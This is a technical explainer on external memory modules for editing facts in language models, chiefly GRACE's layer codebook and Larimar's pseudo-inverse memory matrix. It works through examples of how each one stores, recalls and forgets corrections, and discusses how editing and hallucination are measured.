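# Episodic memory modules for editing facts in language models, and their effect on hallucinated output

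## Background: editing facts, storing corrections and measuring hallucination

An episodic memory module stores corrected facts outside a language model's weights, the numbers set during training. The model reads these facts while it generates text, so engineers can add a correction without retraining it. The word "episodic" comes from psychology, where episodic memory is memory for single events. *Larimar* (Das, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2024) adopted the term for the IBM module of the same name, by analogy with the brain's fast-learning hippocampus and slow-learning neocortex. IBM researchers later compared Larimar with GRACE, an editor introduced in *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022). GRACE keeps its corrections in a list inside one layer of the model. Both groups wanted to reduce hallucination, a term used for two different faults.

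### How a decoder produces text

The decoder of a language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it, and runs the decoder again on the longer text. No step checks whether the text is true. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives an example. After "Lionel Messi is a", the token "footballer" may get a high probability and "carpenter" a low one, because the training text mentions Messi often. After "John Smith is a", the probabilities may be nearly equal, so the chosen word is likely to be wrong.

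A decoder is a stack of layers. GPT-J, one of the decoders that Das and colleagues joined to Larimar, has 28. Each layer turns a token's vector into a new one (4,096 numbers long in GPT-J), and these intermediate vectors are called activations. Within a layer, a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately, while attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Each token has a key and a value for attention. The decoder compares the current token with the earlier keys and takes a weighted mix of the matching values. Earlier keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the program saves them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Anything placed in that cache affects the decoder much as earlier text would, and Larimar's recalled vector reaches the decoder through it.

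### Editing instead of retraining

Language models state some facts incorrectly because the facts have changed since training or because the models learned them wrongly. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the question "Who is the Chief Scientist of OpenAI?" A model with old training data may answer Ilya Sutskever, although the post has passed to Jakub Pachocki. Retraining a model for every such change is too expensive. Hartvigsen and colleagues cite LLaMA, a 2023 model, whose training took 21 days on 2,048 processors, cost over $2.4 million and emitted over 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training, is cheaper but tends to make the model worse at what it already does well.

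An edit is a targeted change that makes the model give a specified new output for a specified input. In their survey *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), Yao, Wang and colleagues write the aim as a function with two cases. Let f be the original model, f* the edited one, and (x′, y′) the edited prompt and its new answer. Then

f*(x) = y′ if x lies in the scope of the edit, and f*(x) = f(x) otherwise.

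Three scores measure how well an editor works. Reliability is the share of edited prompts that get the new answer. Generalization is the share of rephrased prompts that get it. For example, after an edit to "Where was the last Summer Olympics held?", the question "Which city held the last Summer Olympics?" should also get the new answer. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts whose output stays the same, so an edit about OpenAI's chief scientist should not change the answer to "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" When edits are made one after another, reliability also has to be measured on the earlier ones. An editor can do very well on one score and badly on another, and a single number for "edit success" usually measures only reliability.

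### Factual error and unfaithful recall

A factual error is generated text that is false. Unfaithful recall is generated text that departs from the stored reference, which is the correction someone wrote to the memory. That correction may itself be true or false.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which an answer's factual accuracy differs from its consistency with the training data or the supplied text. In one, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 answers a question about the latest Summer Olympics with Tokyo, 2021. By December 2024 that answer was factually wrong, since Paris had held the Games that summer, but it was consistent with the model's training data. In another, the user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but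 unfaithful to the document.

The distinction between faithfulness and factuality goes back at least to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), but papers still define hallucination differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats it as the opposite of faithfulness. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the word for both unfaithful and non-factual output. Bang and colleagues object to that usage and reserve the word for output that conflicts with the training data or the input. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows them. Huang and colleagues, writing about model editors, define hallucination as non-factual content.

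A memory module can directly reduce only unfaithful recall. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has an example in which the input gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, while the true year is 1998. Suppose that someone writes the wrong year to a memory. A decoder that follows the memory perfectly will then produce a factual error, and one that ignores the memory may produce the truth. More generally, if the stored reference is true and the output repeats it, the output is true. So for any prompt that has a stored reference, a factual error needs a false reference or unfaithful recall, and

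P(factual error) ≤ P(false reference) + P(unfaithful recall).

The module acts on the last term. The term before it depends on whoever checks the facts before storing them. If the references are carefully checked, acting on the last term may be enough, because text that strays from its source is seldom true by chance. Maynez and colleagues had people judge news summaries and found that over 90% of the additions not supported by the article were wrong. Those summaries came from 2020 systems, and unsupported additions from newer models may well be correct more often.

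### Where the correction lives

Editors differ most usefully in where they put the new fact.

| Place of the correction | Examples | What an edit does | Original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own weights | ROME, MEMIT | Alters the feed-forward matrices that appear to carry the fact | Changed |
| A codebook inside a layer | GRACE | Saves the prompt's activation and a learned replacement for the layer's output | Unchanged |
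| Added side parameters | WISE, MEMOIR | Trains an extra matrix alongside an existing one, for use on relevant prompts | Unchanged |
| A latent memory matrix | Larimar | Encodes the corrected text as a vector and writes it to a fixed-size table | Unchanged by the edit |
| The prompt | IKE | Puts the corrected text in front of the question | Unchanged |

Changing the weights works well for a single fact but less well as edits accumulate. ROME traces which layer matters for a fact and rewrites one matrix there; MEMIT extends the method to many facts at once. In *MEMOIR*, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025) edited an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model one fact at a time, using question-answer pairs from ZsRE, a standard test set. ROME's reliability was 0.99 after one edit, 0.61 after ten and 0.08 after a hundred, while its locality fell from 0.96 to 0.02 over the same range. AlphaEdit, a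 newer method that constrains each change to protect existing knowledge, still had a reliability of 0.84 after 1,000 edits, but only 0.02 after 7,000. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) still lists forgetting under accumulated edits as a weakness of weight editing, and adds that edited facts tend to revert to the old answer.

Yao and colleagues tested IKE, which puts the new fact and worked demonstrations in the prompt. With GPT-J on ZsRE, it reached 99.96% reliability but only 59.21% locality. They suggest that the added text disturbs answers to unrelated questions. Some systems therefore use a scope detector, which decides whether a prompt concerns a stored edit, and apply the correction only when it does.

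The three remaining families are designed to keep the weights intact without filling up the prompt, but they also have drawbacks. According to *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), the risk of overfitting grows with the number of added parameters. GRACE's list can grow with every edit, while Larimar stores all the encodings jointly in a table of fixed size, so they have to share space.

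Researchers disagree about which of these methods count as memory, particularly GRACE. Kollias, Das and Chaudhury (2024), in *Generation Constraint Scaling Can Mitigate Hallucination*, which compares Larimar with GRACE on biographies, describe the models used with GRACE as "standard, non-memory-augmented". Huang and colleagues use GRACE as their typical example of a memory-based method. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, call it "working memory", while Yao and colleagues classify it under additional parameters, separate from memory-based models. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024) also treats additional parameters and external memory as separate classes. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) puts GRACE among external modules and WISE among memory systems. Das and colleagues, at IBM, describe GRACE in one passage as an adaptor in a layer and cite it in another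 as work that updates external memories.

I would not leave this as a matter of taste.

 

*Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a memory as any persistent state that is written, can be addressed by later steps, and steadily influences the output. GRACE's codebook meets this definition, but Kollias and colleagues have a narrower one in mind. Larimar produces one vector when it writes a text and another when it recalls that text, and an engineer can compare the two and adjust the second. GRACE returns the replacement activation exactly as stored, so it has no such pair to compare. The biography experiment therefore compares two kinds of memory, and its result cannot show whether having a memory helps.

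### The WikiBio biographies

The biographies come from Manakul and colleagues, who needed labelled hallucinations to test a detector. They drew 238 subjects at random from WikiBio, a dataset of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles, using only the longest fifth of its test set to avoid very obscure people. They then had GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) write a Wikipedia-style passage on each. The passages average about 185 tokens and contain 1,908 sentences in total.

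Annotators labelled 761 sentences (39.9%) as major inaccurate, which means entirely hallucinated, 631 (33.1%) as minor inaccurate, and 516 (27.0%) as accurate. Two annotators labelled each of 201 sentences, and the harsher label was used when they disagreed. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.595 with three labels and 0.748 with the two inaccurate labels merged, so they distinguished accurate from inaccurate sentences more reliably than minor from major inaccuracies.

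One subject, Sir John Russell Reynolds, was a British neurologist born in Romsey, Hampshire, in 1828, but GPT-3's output described him as a lawyer and judge born in London in 1820.

Hartvigsen and colleagues turned the collection into an editing task by replacing each inaccurate sentence with the corresponding one from Wikipedia. This gives 1,392 edits, the sum of the 761 and 631 above, although they report 592 accurate sentences where Manakul and colleagues count 516. GPT-3 made the original mistakes, and the models being edited are different ones that might not have made them. The task also has no generalization score, and Wang and colleagues say in the MEMOIR paper that no suitable metric exists. Good results on the biographies can therefore be evidence of reliability and locality, but not of whether the edits hold for rephrased prompts.

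### Perplexity, ROUGE-L and Jaccard similarity

Perplexity measures how likely a model finds a given text. If the text has J tokens and the model gives the j-th one probability p_j, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/J) × Σ log p_j ).

The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a model that gives every correct token a probability of 1. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one tenth scores 10. The GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR papers use the perplexity of the replacement text as their reliability score on the biographies.

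The perplexity calculation uses teacher forcing, which means that at each step the model is given the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. In free generation, which is how people use models, it continues from its own tokens, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. Averaging over tokens can also hide a factual error. Suppose a model gives "Romsey" a probability of 0.1 in the sentence "he was born in Romsey in 1828" and gives every other word a probability of 1. The model would name some other town nine times in ten, but if each word counts as one token, its perplexity is about 1.39, close to the perfect score of 1.

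Kollias and colleagues instead let the models generate text and compared it with the real entry using two overlap scores, ROUGE-L and Jaccard similarity. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the real entry, precision is its length divided by the length of the output, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two. Jaccard similarity ignores order and repetition, and is the number of distinct tokens the texts share divided by the number of distinct tokens that occur in either.

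Suppose the reference is "he was born in Romsey in 1828" and the model writes "he was born in London in 1828". Both have seven words, and six of them match in order, so precision, recall and ROUGE-L are all 6/7, or 0.86. Jaccard counts the repeated "in" once, so the sentences share five of seven distinct words (he, was, born, in, 1828), which gives 5/7, or 0.71. Both scores are high even though the birthplace is false. If the model instead writes "in 1828 he was born in Romsey", which is true and faithful, Jaccard rises to 1. But the longest ordered match is only five words, so ROUGE-L falls to 5/7, which is lower than the false sentence's score.

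Maynez and colleagues found the same problem in real summaries. One of their systems changed the MP Zac Goldsmith to "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and wrote that he had been elected mayor of London, in fluent prose that still overlapped with the reference summary. Entailment measures, which estimate whether the source text implies the summary, matched human judgments of faithfulness more closely than ROUGE did. Such a measure ought to detect London in place of Romsey, but Kollias and colleagues report only the two overlap scores.

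## GRACE: a codebook of corrections inside one layer

Hartvigsen and colleagues built GRACE (General Retrieval Adapters for Continual Editing) for a deployed model whose mistakes are found one at a time. The editor receives only the prompt that the model got wrong and the right answer, without rephrasings, training data or practice edits. The version of the paper they published in 2023 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, covers models that are small by today's standards. The largest, GPT2-XL, has 1.5 billion parameters.

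### Looking up a correction

GRACE wraps one layer of the model in a codebook. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is a copy of the activation that entered the layer when the model read the faulty prompt. The value is a vector of the same length as the layer's normal output. For a new prompt, the program takes the incoming activation h, finds the nearest key k by Euclidean (straight-line) distance, and computes

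layer output = v if d(h, k) < ε, and f(h) otherwise,

where v is that key's value, ε its radius and f the original layer. Using f(h) is called deferral, and it leaves the model computing exactly what it did before any editing. An edit can therefore disturb an unrelated prompt only if the prompt's activation happens to land inside a radius.

GRACE learns the value, starting from either random numbers or a copy of the layer's ordinary output. At each of 100 gradient steps, it inserts the value into the layer, runs the model on the prompt and the corrected text, and adjusts the value to make the correction more probable. The model's own weights stay frozen. Hartvigsen and colleagues needed a learning rate of 1.0, a hundred times the rate that suited ordinary fine-tuning, because GRACE can influence the output only through this value.

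Each entry is small. In the edited layer of T5, a 60-million-parameter model, the key has 1,024 numbers, the value has 512 and the radius is a single number. Five hundred entries come to 768,500 numbers, or 1.3% of the model's size. The lookup made T5 about 1.32 times slower, and this slowdown stayed constant as the codebook grew to roughly 4,500 entries, because the program compares a query with all the keys at once. An engineer can also inspect the codebook, or undo an edit by deleting its entry.

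### Add, expand and split

Each new entry starts with a default radius, ε_init. Before adding one, GRACE checks whether its region would overlap that of the nearest key by comparing the distance between the two keys with the sum of their radii. If the distance is larger, it adds the entry. If the regions would overlap and the two corrections are the same, it expands the old key's radius instead. If the regions would overlap and the corrections differ, it adds the new key and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys.

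Suppose each activation has only two numbers and ε_init is 1. Four edits arrive, three of them about John Russell Reynolds, the neurologist whose birthplace GPT-3 got wrong.

| Prompt | Activation | Correction | Nearest key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Reynolds born? | (0, 0) | Romsey | None | Add key A, radius 1 |
| Who is OpenAI's chief scientist? | (5, 0) | Jakub Pachocki | A, at distance 5 | Add key B, radius 1 |
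| What was Reynolds's birthplace? | (1.5, 0) | Romsey | A, at distance 1.5 | Expand A to radius 2 |
| When was Reynolds born? | (0, 1.2) | 1828 | A, at distance 1.2 | Split: add key C; A and C get radius 0.6 |

The last edit has a side effect, because a split can undo an earlier expansion. The prompt about Reynolds's birthplace lies 1.5 from A and about 1.9 from C, so it is now outside both radii, and the model goes back to its old answer. *MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an editor with similar rules and reports the same problem on ZsRE, where larger radii caused more conflicts between keys and more forgotten edits.

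The published algorithm expands a radius by adding ε_init, which gives 2 in the example. A Hugging Face copy of the code in EasyEdit, a library of editing methods, instead sets the radius to the distance of the new prompt, here 1.5. That code also decides whether two corrections match by comparing the averages of their token numbers. In a decoder, those averages include a placeholder of −100 for each token of the prompt, so two phrasings of different lengths will almost never match, even if their answers are identical. The code then splits where the published algorithm would expand. This hurts generalization, but only when someone edits several phrasings of one fact.

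### One vector for a whole sentence

Each token has its own activation, so GRACE needs a rule for which one to look up and which to replace. For classification, it copies the stored value to every token. For text generation, it looks up and replaces the activation of the prompt's last token. In trials on T5, replacing only that token's activation did the least damage to unrelated answers when the edit was in an early block, but replacing more tokens' activations did better in the last block.

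A single vector then has to produce an entire sentence. The layers above turn it into probabilities for the first new token, but it can influence later tokens only through the key-value cache, where those layers store keys and values computed from it. In GPT2-XL, Hartvigsen and colleagues edited the first feed-forward matrix of block 36 out of 48, which leaves twelve blocks in which later tokens can be influenced by the correction. Editing higher blocks gave less consistent results.

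One vector can carry that much, at least under good conditions. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) trained a vector for each sentence in a set and added it inside a small GPT-2 at the first step only. The model then generated text by always choosing the most probable token. With the vector added in the middle of the network, the output scored 99.8 out of 100 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlapping word sequences. The score fell to 6.3 when they added the vector after the last feed-forward layer, even though they added it at every step. GRACE edits a layer three quarters of the way up the network, well before that point.

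Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text one trained input vector can hold. For Pythia-1.4B, close to GPT2-XL in size, one vector could hold up to 160 tokens of a book at 99% accuracy, scored with teacher forcing. They found that the limit depends less on the text's length than on how unpredictable it is, and for this model it was about 793 bits. The GPT-3 sentences in the biographies average 23 tokens. If a replacement sentence is equally long and has a perplexity of 132.7, the average before editing, it contains 23 × log₂ 132.7, or about 160 bits. On that estimate, capacity should not be the obstacle, although an input vector passes through every layer and GRACE's passes through only a quarter of them.

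### Question answering and court opinions

In two of the three original experiments, the answers are short and recur. For ZsRE, Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to make 1,000 edits to T5, from 200 questions in five phrasings each. They scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. T5 started at 0.31 on ZsRE and scored 0.96 on the edited questions after all the edits. Its score on Natural Questions, which it was trained for, fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Fine-tuning with periodic retraining on all past edits reached 0.99 on the edits, but its score on Natural Questions fell to 0.27.

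The codebook needed only 137 keys for those 1,000 edits, because different phrasings of a question can share a key, and so can different questions with the same answer. For example, one key covered three ways of asking what type of voice the singer Gemma Bosini has.

The other experiment used BERT, a 110-million-parameter classifier, to sort US Supreme Court opinions by topic. Its training cases dated from 1946 to 1982, and the researchers edited it on cases from 1991 to 2009, after the labelling rules had shifted. Before editing, its accuracy on these later cases was 0.55. After 381 edits with GRACE, accuracy was 0.82 on the edited cases and 0.81 on a separate set from 1982 to 1991. Fine-tuning with retraining reached a similar 0.83 on the edited cases but only 0.67 on the separate set. GRACE used 252 keys for only 11 topics, about one for every 1.5 edits, evidently because the layer's activations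 for long documents with the same label are not close together.

### The biographies

The biography task is harder because each correction is a full sentence. The prompt is GPT-3's text up to the faulty sentence, and the target is the sentence at the same position in the Wikipedia entry. These two sentences may deal with different facts, so some "corrections" probably change the subject. The prompts can also contain GPT-3's earlier errors. If an edited model wrote a biography by itself and got the first sentence right, the text before the second sentence would no longer match the prompt behind the second key, and the lookup might miss. The experiment doesn't measure how often that would happen, because it always supplies GPT-3's version of the earlier text.

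GPT2-XL wrote biographies poorly and assigned low probability even to the accurate sentences. Hartvigsen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on the already accurate sentences, mixed with 200 random ones from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Their main text counts 592 accurate sentences, but their appendix and Manakul and colleagues both give 516, so 592 is probably an error. They then made 1,392 edits in sequence and measured perplexity on three kinds of text.

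| Editor | Edited sentences | OpenWebText | Already accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before editing) | 132.7 | 15.98 | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuning on each edit | 28.14 | 1,449.3 | 107.76 |
| ROME | 103.82 | 30.28 | 14.02 |
| Soft-attention memory | 79.30 | 25.47 | 10.07 |
| GRACE | 7.14 | 15.84 | 10.00 |

GRACE has by far the lowest perplexity on the corrections, and its score on ordinary web text barely changed. Fine-tuning taught the model the corrections fairly well but ruined it for everything else. ROME hardly improved on the unedited model, but the test put it at a disadvantage. ROME is designed for facts made of a subject, a relation and an object, not free sentences. It also had to edit block 36, like every other editor, rather than a layer chosen for it.

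The soft-attention memory is a variant of GRACE that Hartvigsen and colleagues built for comparison. It has 50 trainable vectors, and a small network weights them for each input. The weighted average replaces the layer's output. This variant did badly on the other tasks too, with an F1 of 0.27 on the edited ZsRE questions. It may do worse than GRACE because it blends its entries instead of keeping them separate, because it has no distance test and so alters the output for every input, or because each new edit retrains all 50 vectors and can overwrite what they held. Larimar also blends its entries but does not write them by gradient descent, so the result is weak evidence about Larimar.

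The small rise on the accurate sentences, from 8.7 to 10.00, may come from a slight difference in how the starting figure was calculated. GRACE changes nothing when it defers, so a real rise would mean that keys were matching prompts that needed no correction. But the soft-attention memory ended at 10.07, and Defer, an editor that uses a trained network to choose when to override the layer, ended at 10.04. Three such different methods would be unlikely to raise the figure by almost the same amount.

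The reported editing time also looks doubtful. Hartvigsen and colleagues report an average of 0.13 seconds per GRACE edit on GPT2-XL, but Yu and colleagues measured 47.55 edits a minute, or about 1.3 seconds each, on a T5 model 25 times smaller. The 0.13 seconds may be the time for a single gradient step.

### What a perplexity of 7.14 means

A perplexity of 7.14 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.14 for each correct token, up from less than 0.01 before editing. Even after this large improvement, if a 23-token sentence had exactly this perplexity, a model sampling at random would reproduce it word for word less than once in a billion billion attempts. Always choosing the most probable token could do much better, or could produce an error as early as the first name. Hartvigsen and colleagues write of "selectively inserting tokens that generate full sentences", but they computed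 their score with teacher forcing and did not measure the accuracy of text the model writes on its own. Kollias and colleagues later had GRACE write biographies for their comparison with Larimar.

MELO's results suggest that GRACE's weak point is the stored value, not the lookup. Yu and colleagues ran the same biography task on GPT2-XL, with keys from the same layer and the same starting radius. GRACE supplies one replacement vector, but MELO adjusts the weights of two layers by switching on a LoRA block, a pair of small trained matrices, in each. The adjustment acts on every token. Perplexity on the edited sentences fell to 1.04. At that perplexity, random sampling would reproduce a 23-token sentence about 41% of the time.

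MELO scored slightly worse than GRACE on web text, 17.45 against 15.84. Its perplexity on the accurate sentences was 2.66, which Yu and colleagues count as a success. That is far below the unedited model's 8.7, so MELO's blocks were probably active on those prompts too. This helped here, but it is strictly a failure of locality.

### Why almost every edit needed its own key

On the biographies, GRACE created 1,341 keys for 1,392 edits. Edits can share a key only if their corrections match, and nearly every correction was a unique sentence. The radii therefore almost never expanded, and either stayed at their starting size or shrank in splits.

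The test prompts were the same prompts used for editing, so their activations lie at distance zero from their keys, inside any radius. The codebook therefore worked as a table of exact prompts in this experiment, and the score of 7.14 reflects how well the gradient steps trained the values, regardless of the radii. GRACE also retains early edits well by design, because a later edit with a different correction leaves old keys and values unchanged.

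Evidence on rephrasings comes only from ZsRE. In a longer experiment, Hartvigsen and colleagues made 3,000 edits to T5 and tested it on held-out phrasings. Editing the middle blocks generalized best. A larger ε_init helped with new phrasings but did more harm to unrelated answers. In a separate run of 1,000 inputs with a small ε_init of 0.1, 60% of the held-out phrasings eventually fell within some key's radius, but this took 547 entries. Yu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.94 for GRACE on held-out phrasings with a small T5.

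These figures overstate how well GRACE generalizes, because the editors had already corrected other phrasings of the same questions. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) report in *HoReN* that, with one phrasing per fact, generalization on Llama and other newer decoders was between 0.01 and 0.06. *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (2024) offers an explanation. It compared last-token activations in CodeLlama, a model for writing code, and found that rephrasings and unrelated prompts lie at about the same distances from the original prompt. No fixed radius can then include the rephrasings and exclude the unrelated prompts.

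The codebook itself may not be the problem. Fang and colleagues kept it but compared activations by direction instead of distance, and moved each query closer to similar keys before matching. Generalization after 1,000 edits rose to between 0.84 and 0.93. They also built the query from several tokens at the end of the prompt instead of one, so the new measure alone does not explain the improvement. The choice of token could matter a good deal for the biographies, because most of those prompts end with a complete sentence and the key is therefore usually the activation of a full stop.

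### Edits without consequences

GRACE also edits each behaviour in isolation, a limit that Hartvigsen and colleagues call implication. If an edit changes the model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, its answer about the second-to-last pandemic does not change, even though that answer should now be swine flu.

Widening the radius would not solve this. Suppose an engineer has corrected Reynolds's birthplace to Romsey, and a user asks which county Reynolds was born in. If the question falls outside the radius, the model gives the same answer as before the correction. If it falls inside, the stored value pushes the model towards "Romsey", because that value was trained to produce that text. The right answer is Hampshire, but nothing in the codebook links Romsey to Hampshire.

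## Larimar: how facts are written to memory and read by the decoder

Larimar writes a correction with a few matrix multiplications, whereas GRACE learns each stored value with 100 gradient steps. Larimar has three parts: an encoder, a memory matrix and a decoder. The encoder, BERT-large, turns a text into an encoding of 768 numbers. The memory matrix holds the encodings of the texts written to it. The decoder is GPT2-large in Larimar-1.3B and GPT-J in Larimar-6B. To make an edit, Larimar encodes the corrected text and writes the encoding to the memory. To answer a prompt, it encodes the prompt, gets a readout from the memory, and gives the decoder both the prompt and the readout.

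The analogy with the fast hippocampus and the slow neocortex comes from complementary learning systems, a theory of the brain. In Larimar, the memory matrix plays the role of the hippocampus and the decoder's weights play that of the neocortex. The analogy is loose because, in the theory, the hippocampus also replays its memories until the neocortex absorbs them. Larimar has no such step, so a correction stays in the matrix until someone removes it.

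### From Kanerva's memory to the pseudo-inverse

An ordinary computer memory keeps each item in one place and needs the exact address to return it. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1992) describes an alternative that began as a model of human long-term memory. Its addresses are about 1,000 bits long, so there are far too many possible addresses for each to have its own location. The memory might instead have a million locations at random addresses, and an address activates every location whose own address differs from it by no more than a set number of bits.

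To store a word, the memory adds it to every active location. Each location has one counter per bit, which goes up for a 1 and down for a 0. To retrieve a word, the memory sums the counters of the active locations and returns a 1 wherever the sum is positive. A slightly wrong address still activates many of the right locations, so the right word usually dominates the sum. Kanerva stored nine noisy versions of a picture of a circle and queried the memory with a tenth, and it returned a cleaner circle than any of the ten. Merging similar entries is useful for noisy pictures but could be harmful for facts, because two people with similar biographies should stay distinct.

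Wu, Wayne and colleagues (2018), in *The Kanerva Machine*, adapted the idea to neural networks. They replaced random bits with learned encodings and stored these in a table of K rows and C columns, with a probability distribution over its contents. A read returns a weighted sum of the rows. A write uses Bayes' rule, which in this case takes a simple form:

new memory = old memory + gain × (encoding − what the memory now returns).

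If the memory already returns the encoding, the write changes nothing. Wu and colleagues tested the memory on images, for example by writing 32 handwritten characters at a time to a table of 64 rows. The weights spread over many rows, so the stored characters overlapped in the table.

*Learning Attractor Dynamics for Generative Memory* (2018) kept the probability distribution, but *Kanerva++* (2021) replaced it with a plain table of numbers and reported faster training and better results. Pham, Le and colleagues also used a plain table in *Generative Pseudo-Inverse Memory* (2022). They argued that Bayesian updating makes recall less accurate because it pulls the memory towards its starting state, which may hold only blurry information. Their method looks for the table that best reproduces the new encodings. They tested recall on handwritten characters using cosine similarity, which compares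 the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The similarity between what they wrote to memory and what they read back was almost 1, against about 0.82 for the 2018 model.

All these tests used images. Das and colleagues took over the equations of Pham and colleagues and joined the memory to a language model.

### Writing and reading

Let Z be a table with one row for each text's encoding, and let M₀ be the prior memory, which Larimar learns during training. A write has two steps:

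W₀ = Z M₀⁺

M = W₀⁺ Z

The first step computes addressing weights, which specify how much of each memory row to use for each text. The second computes a new memory M whose rows, combined with those weights, come as close as possible to the encodings. A read computes new weights from the encoding z of the query and uses them to combine the rows of M:

w = z M⁺

readout = w M

The sign ⁺ stands for the pseudo-inverse. An ordinary inverse undoes multiplication by a matrix, but only some square matrices have one. Most of the matrices here are rectangular, so the pseudo-inverse is used instead. For an equation AX = B, the product A⁺B is the X that minimizes the sum of the squared errors. If several do equally well, it is the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares. The pseudo-inverse of a single row of numbers is the same numbers written as a column and divided by the sum of their squares.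 For example, the pseudo-inverse of the row (1, 2) is the column (0.2, 0.4), because 1² + 2² = 5.

Pham and colleagues approximate the pseudo-inverse of A by repeating the formula D → 2D − DAD seven times. When A and D are ordinary numbers, D approaches the reciprocal of A. For A = 2, whose reciprocal is 0.5, a first guess of 0.3 becomes 0.42, then 0.487, then 0.4997.

Suppose encodings have only three numbers, and the prior memory has two rows, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Someone writes "Reynolds was born in Romsey", which the encoder turns into (1, 2, 2).

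| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the writing weights | The closest that the prior rows come to (1, 2, 2) is (1, 2, 0) | Weights (1, 2) |
| Compute the new memory | (0.2, 0.4) as a column, times (1, 2, 2) | Rows (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8, 0.8) |
| Check the write | 1 × first row + 2 × second row | (1, 2, 2), the original encoding |
| Encode the prompt "Reynolds was born in" | Done by the encoder | (1, 1, 0) |
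| Find the reading weights | (1, 1, 0) times the pseudo-inverse of the new memory | Weights (0.33, 0.67) |
| Compute the readout | 0.33 × first row + 0.67 × second row | (0.33, 0.67, 0.67) |

The fact is now split between the two rows. The readout has exactly the same direction as the written encoding but only a third of its length. Kollias and colleagues found a similar shrinkage in Larimar itself.

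The read equations return the combination of written encodings closest to the query's encoding. If the memory holds a single fact, every query returns some multiple of that fact's encoding. A question about OpenAI's chief scientist, with the encoding (0, 0, 1), would return (0.22, 0.44, 0.44), a scaled-down version of the encoding for Reynolds's birthplace. GRACE would defer because the question falls outside the key's radius, but Larimar's read has no such test.

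Adding facts creates a different problem, because the best combination of encodings gets closer to the query as the number of encodings grows. The query encodes a prompt without its answer, so a readout close to it gives the decoder little information about the correction. The basic equations therefore suit a memory with few facts.

Das and colleagues used another addressing rule when they wrote facts in large batches. They computed the weights for both writing and reading from the prompt alone, using a fixed reference memory in place of M₀ and M, so the same prompt always produces the same weights. The memory returns each full encoding exactly if the weights of the different facts are linearly independent, which requires at least as many rows as facts. A reference memory of random numbers worked about as well as the trained one.

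A rephrased prompt produces slightly different weights, so for tests with rephrasings they mostly used a third rule. It compares the prompt's encoding with each row of the reference memory and gives row k a weight proportional to

exp( −d_k² / (2ασ²) ),

where d_k is the distance to that row and σ the distance to the nearest one. They set α to 0.001. A row just 1% farther away than the nearest then gets less than a ten-thousandth of its weight. In practice this addresses a single row, much as GRACE looks up its nearest key. For sequential editing, Das and colleagues built the reference memory from the prompts of all 1,000 edits before making the first one. A deployed system could not do that, because nobody would know the later prompts yet.

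### Updating and forgetting

The basic write replaces the whole memory. To add facts one at a time, Larimar also keeps a square matrix C, which records how earlier writes have used the rows. For each new encoding Z with weights W, it computes

C_new = C + α WᵀW

M_new = M + α C_new⁻¹ Wᵀ (Z − WM),

where Wᵀ is W turned on its side. This α is a sign and has nothing to do with the 0.001 above. The expression in brackets is again the new encoding minus what the memory now returns, as in the Kanerva Machine. With α = 1 the update writes a fact, and the result is the same as if Larimar had fitted all the facts at once. With α = −1 it removes a fact and leaves the best fit to the others.

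The smallest example is a memory with one row, which has to share that row between two facts. Both have the weight 1.

| Step | C | M |
|---|---|---|
| Write (4, 0) | 1 | (4, 0) |
| Write (0, 4) | 2 | (4, 0) + ½ × (−4, 4) = (2, 2) |
| Forget (0, 4) | 1 | (2, 2) − 1 × (−2, 2) = (4, 0) |

After the second write, the memory returns the average of the two encodings, so neither fact can be read from it. The forgetting step restores the first fact perfectly.

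This works because the memory was overfull. If there is room for every fact, the memory returns each encoding exactly, so the bracketed term is zero and a forgetting step subtracts nothing. The "forgotten" fact can still be read back. (C_new also has no ordinary inverse in that case, so the program needs a pseudo-inverse.) The step still reduces C, so a new encoding written with the same weights replaces the old one completely. Without the forgetting step, the memory would return the average of the two.

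In their forgetting tests, Das and colleagues always replaced the removed fact by writing the same prompt with the answer "unknown". This makes forgetting effective in a memory with spare room because the replacement hides the old answer, which the sign change alone would not do.

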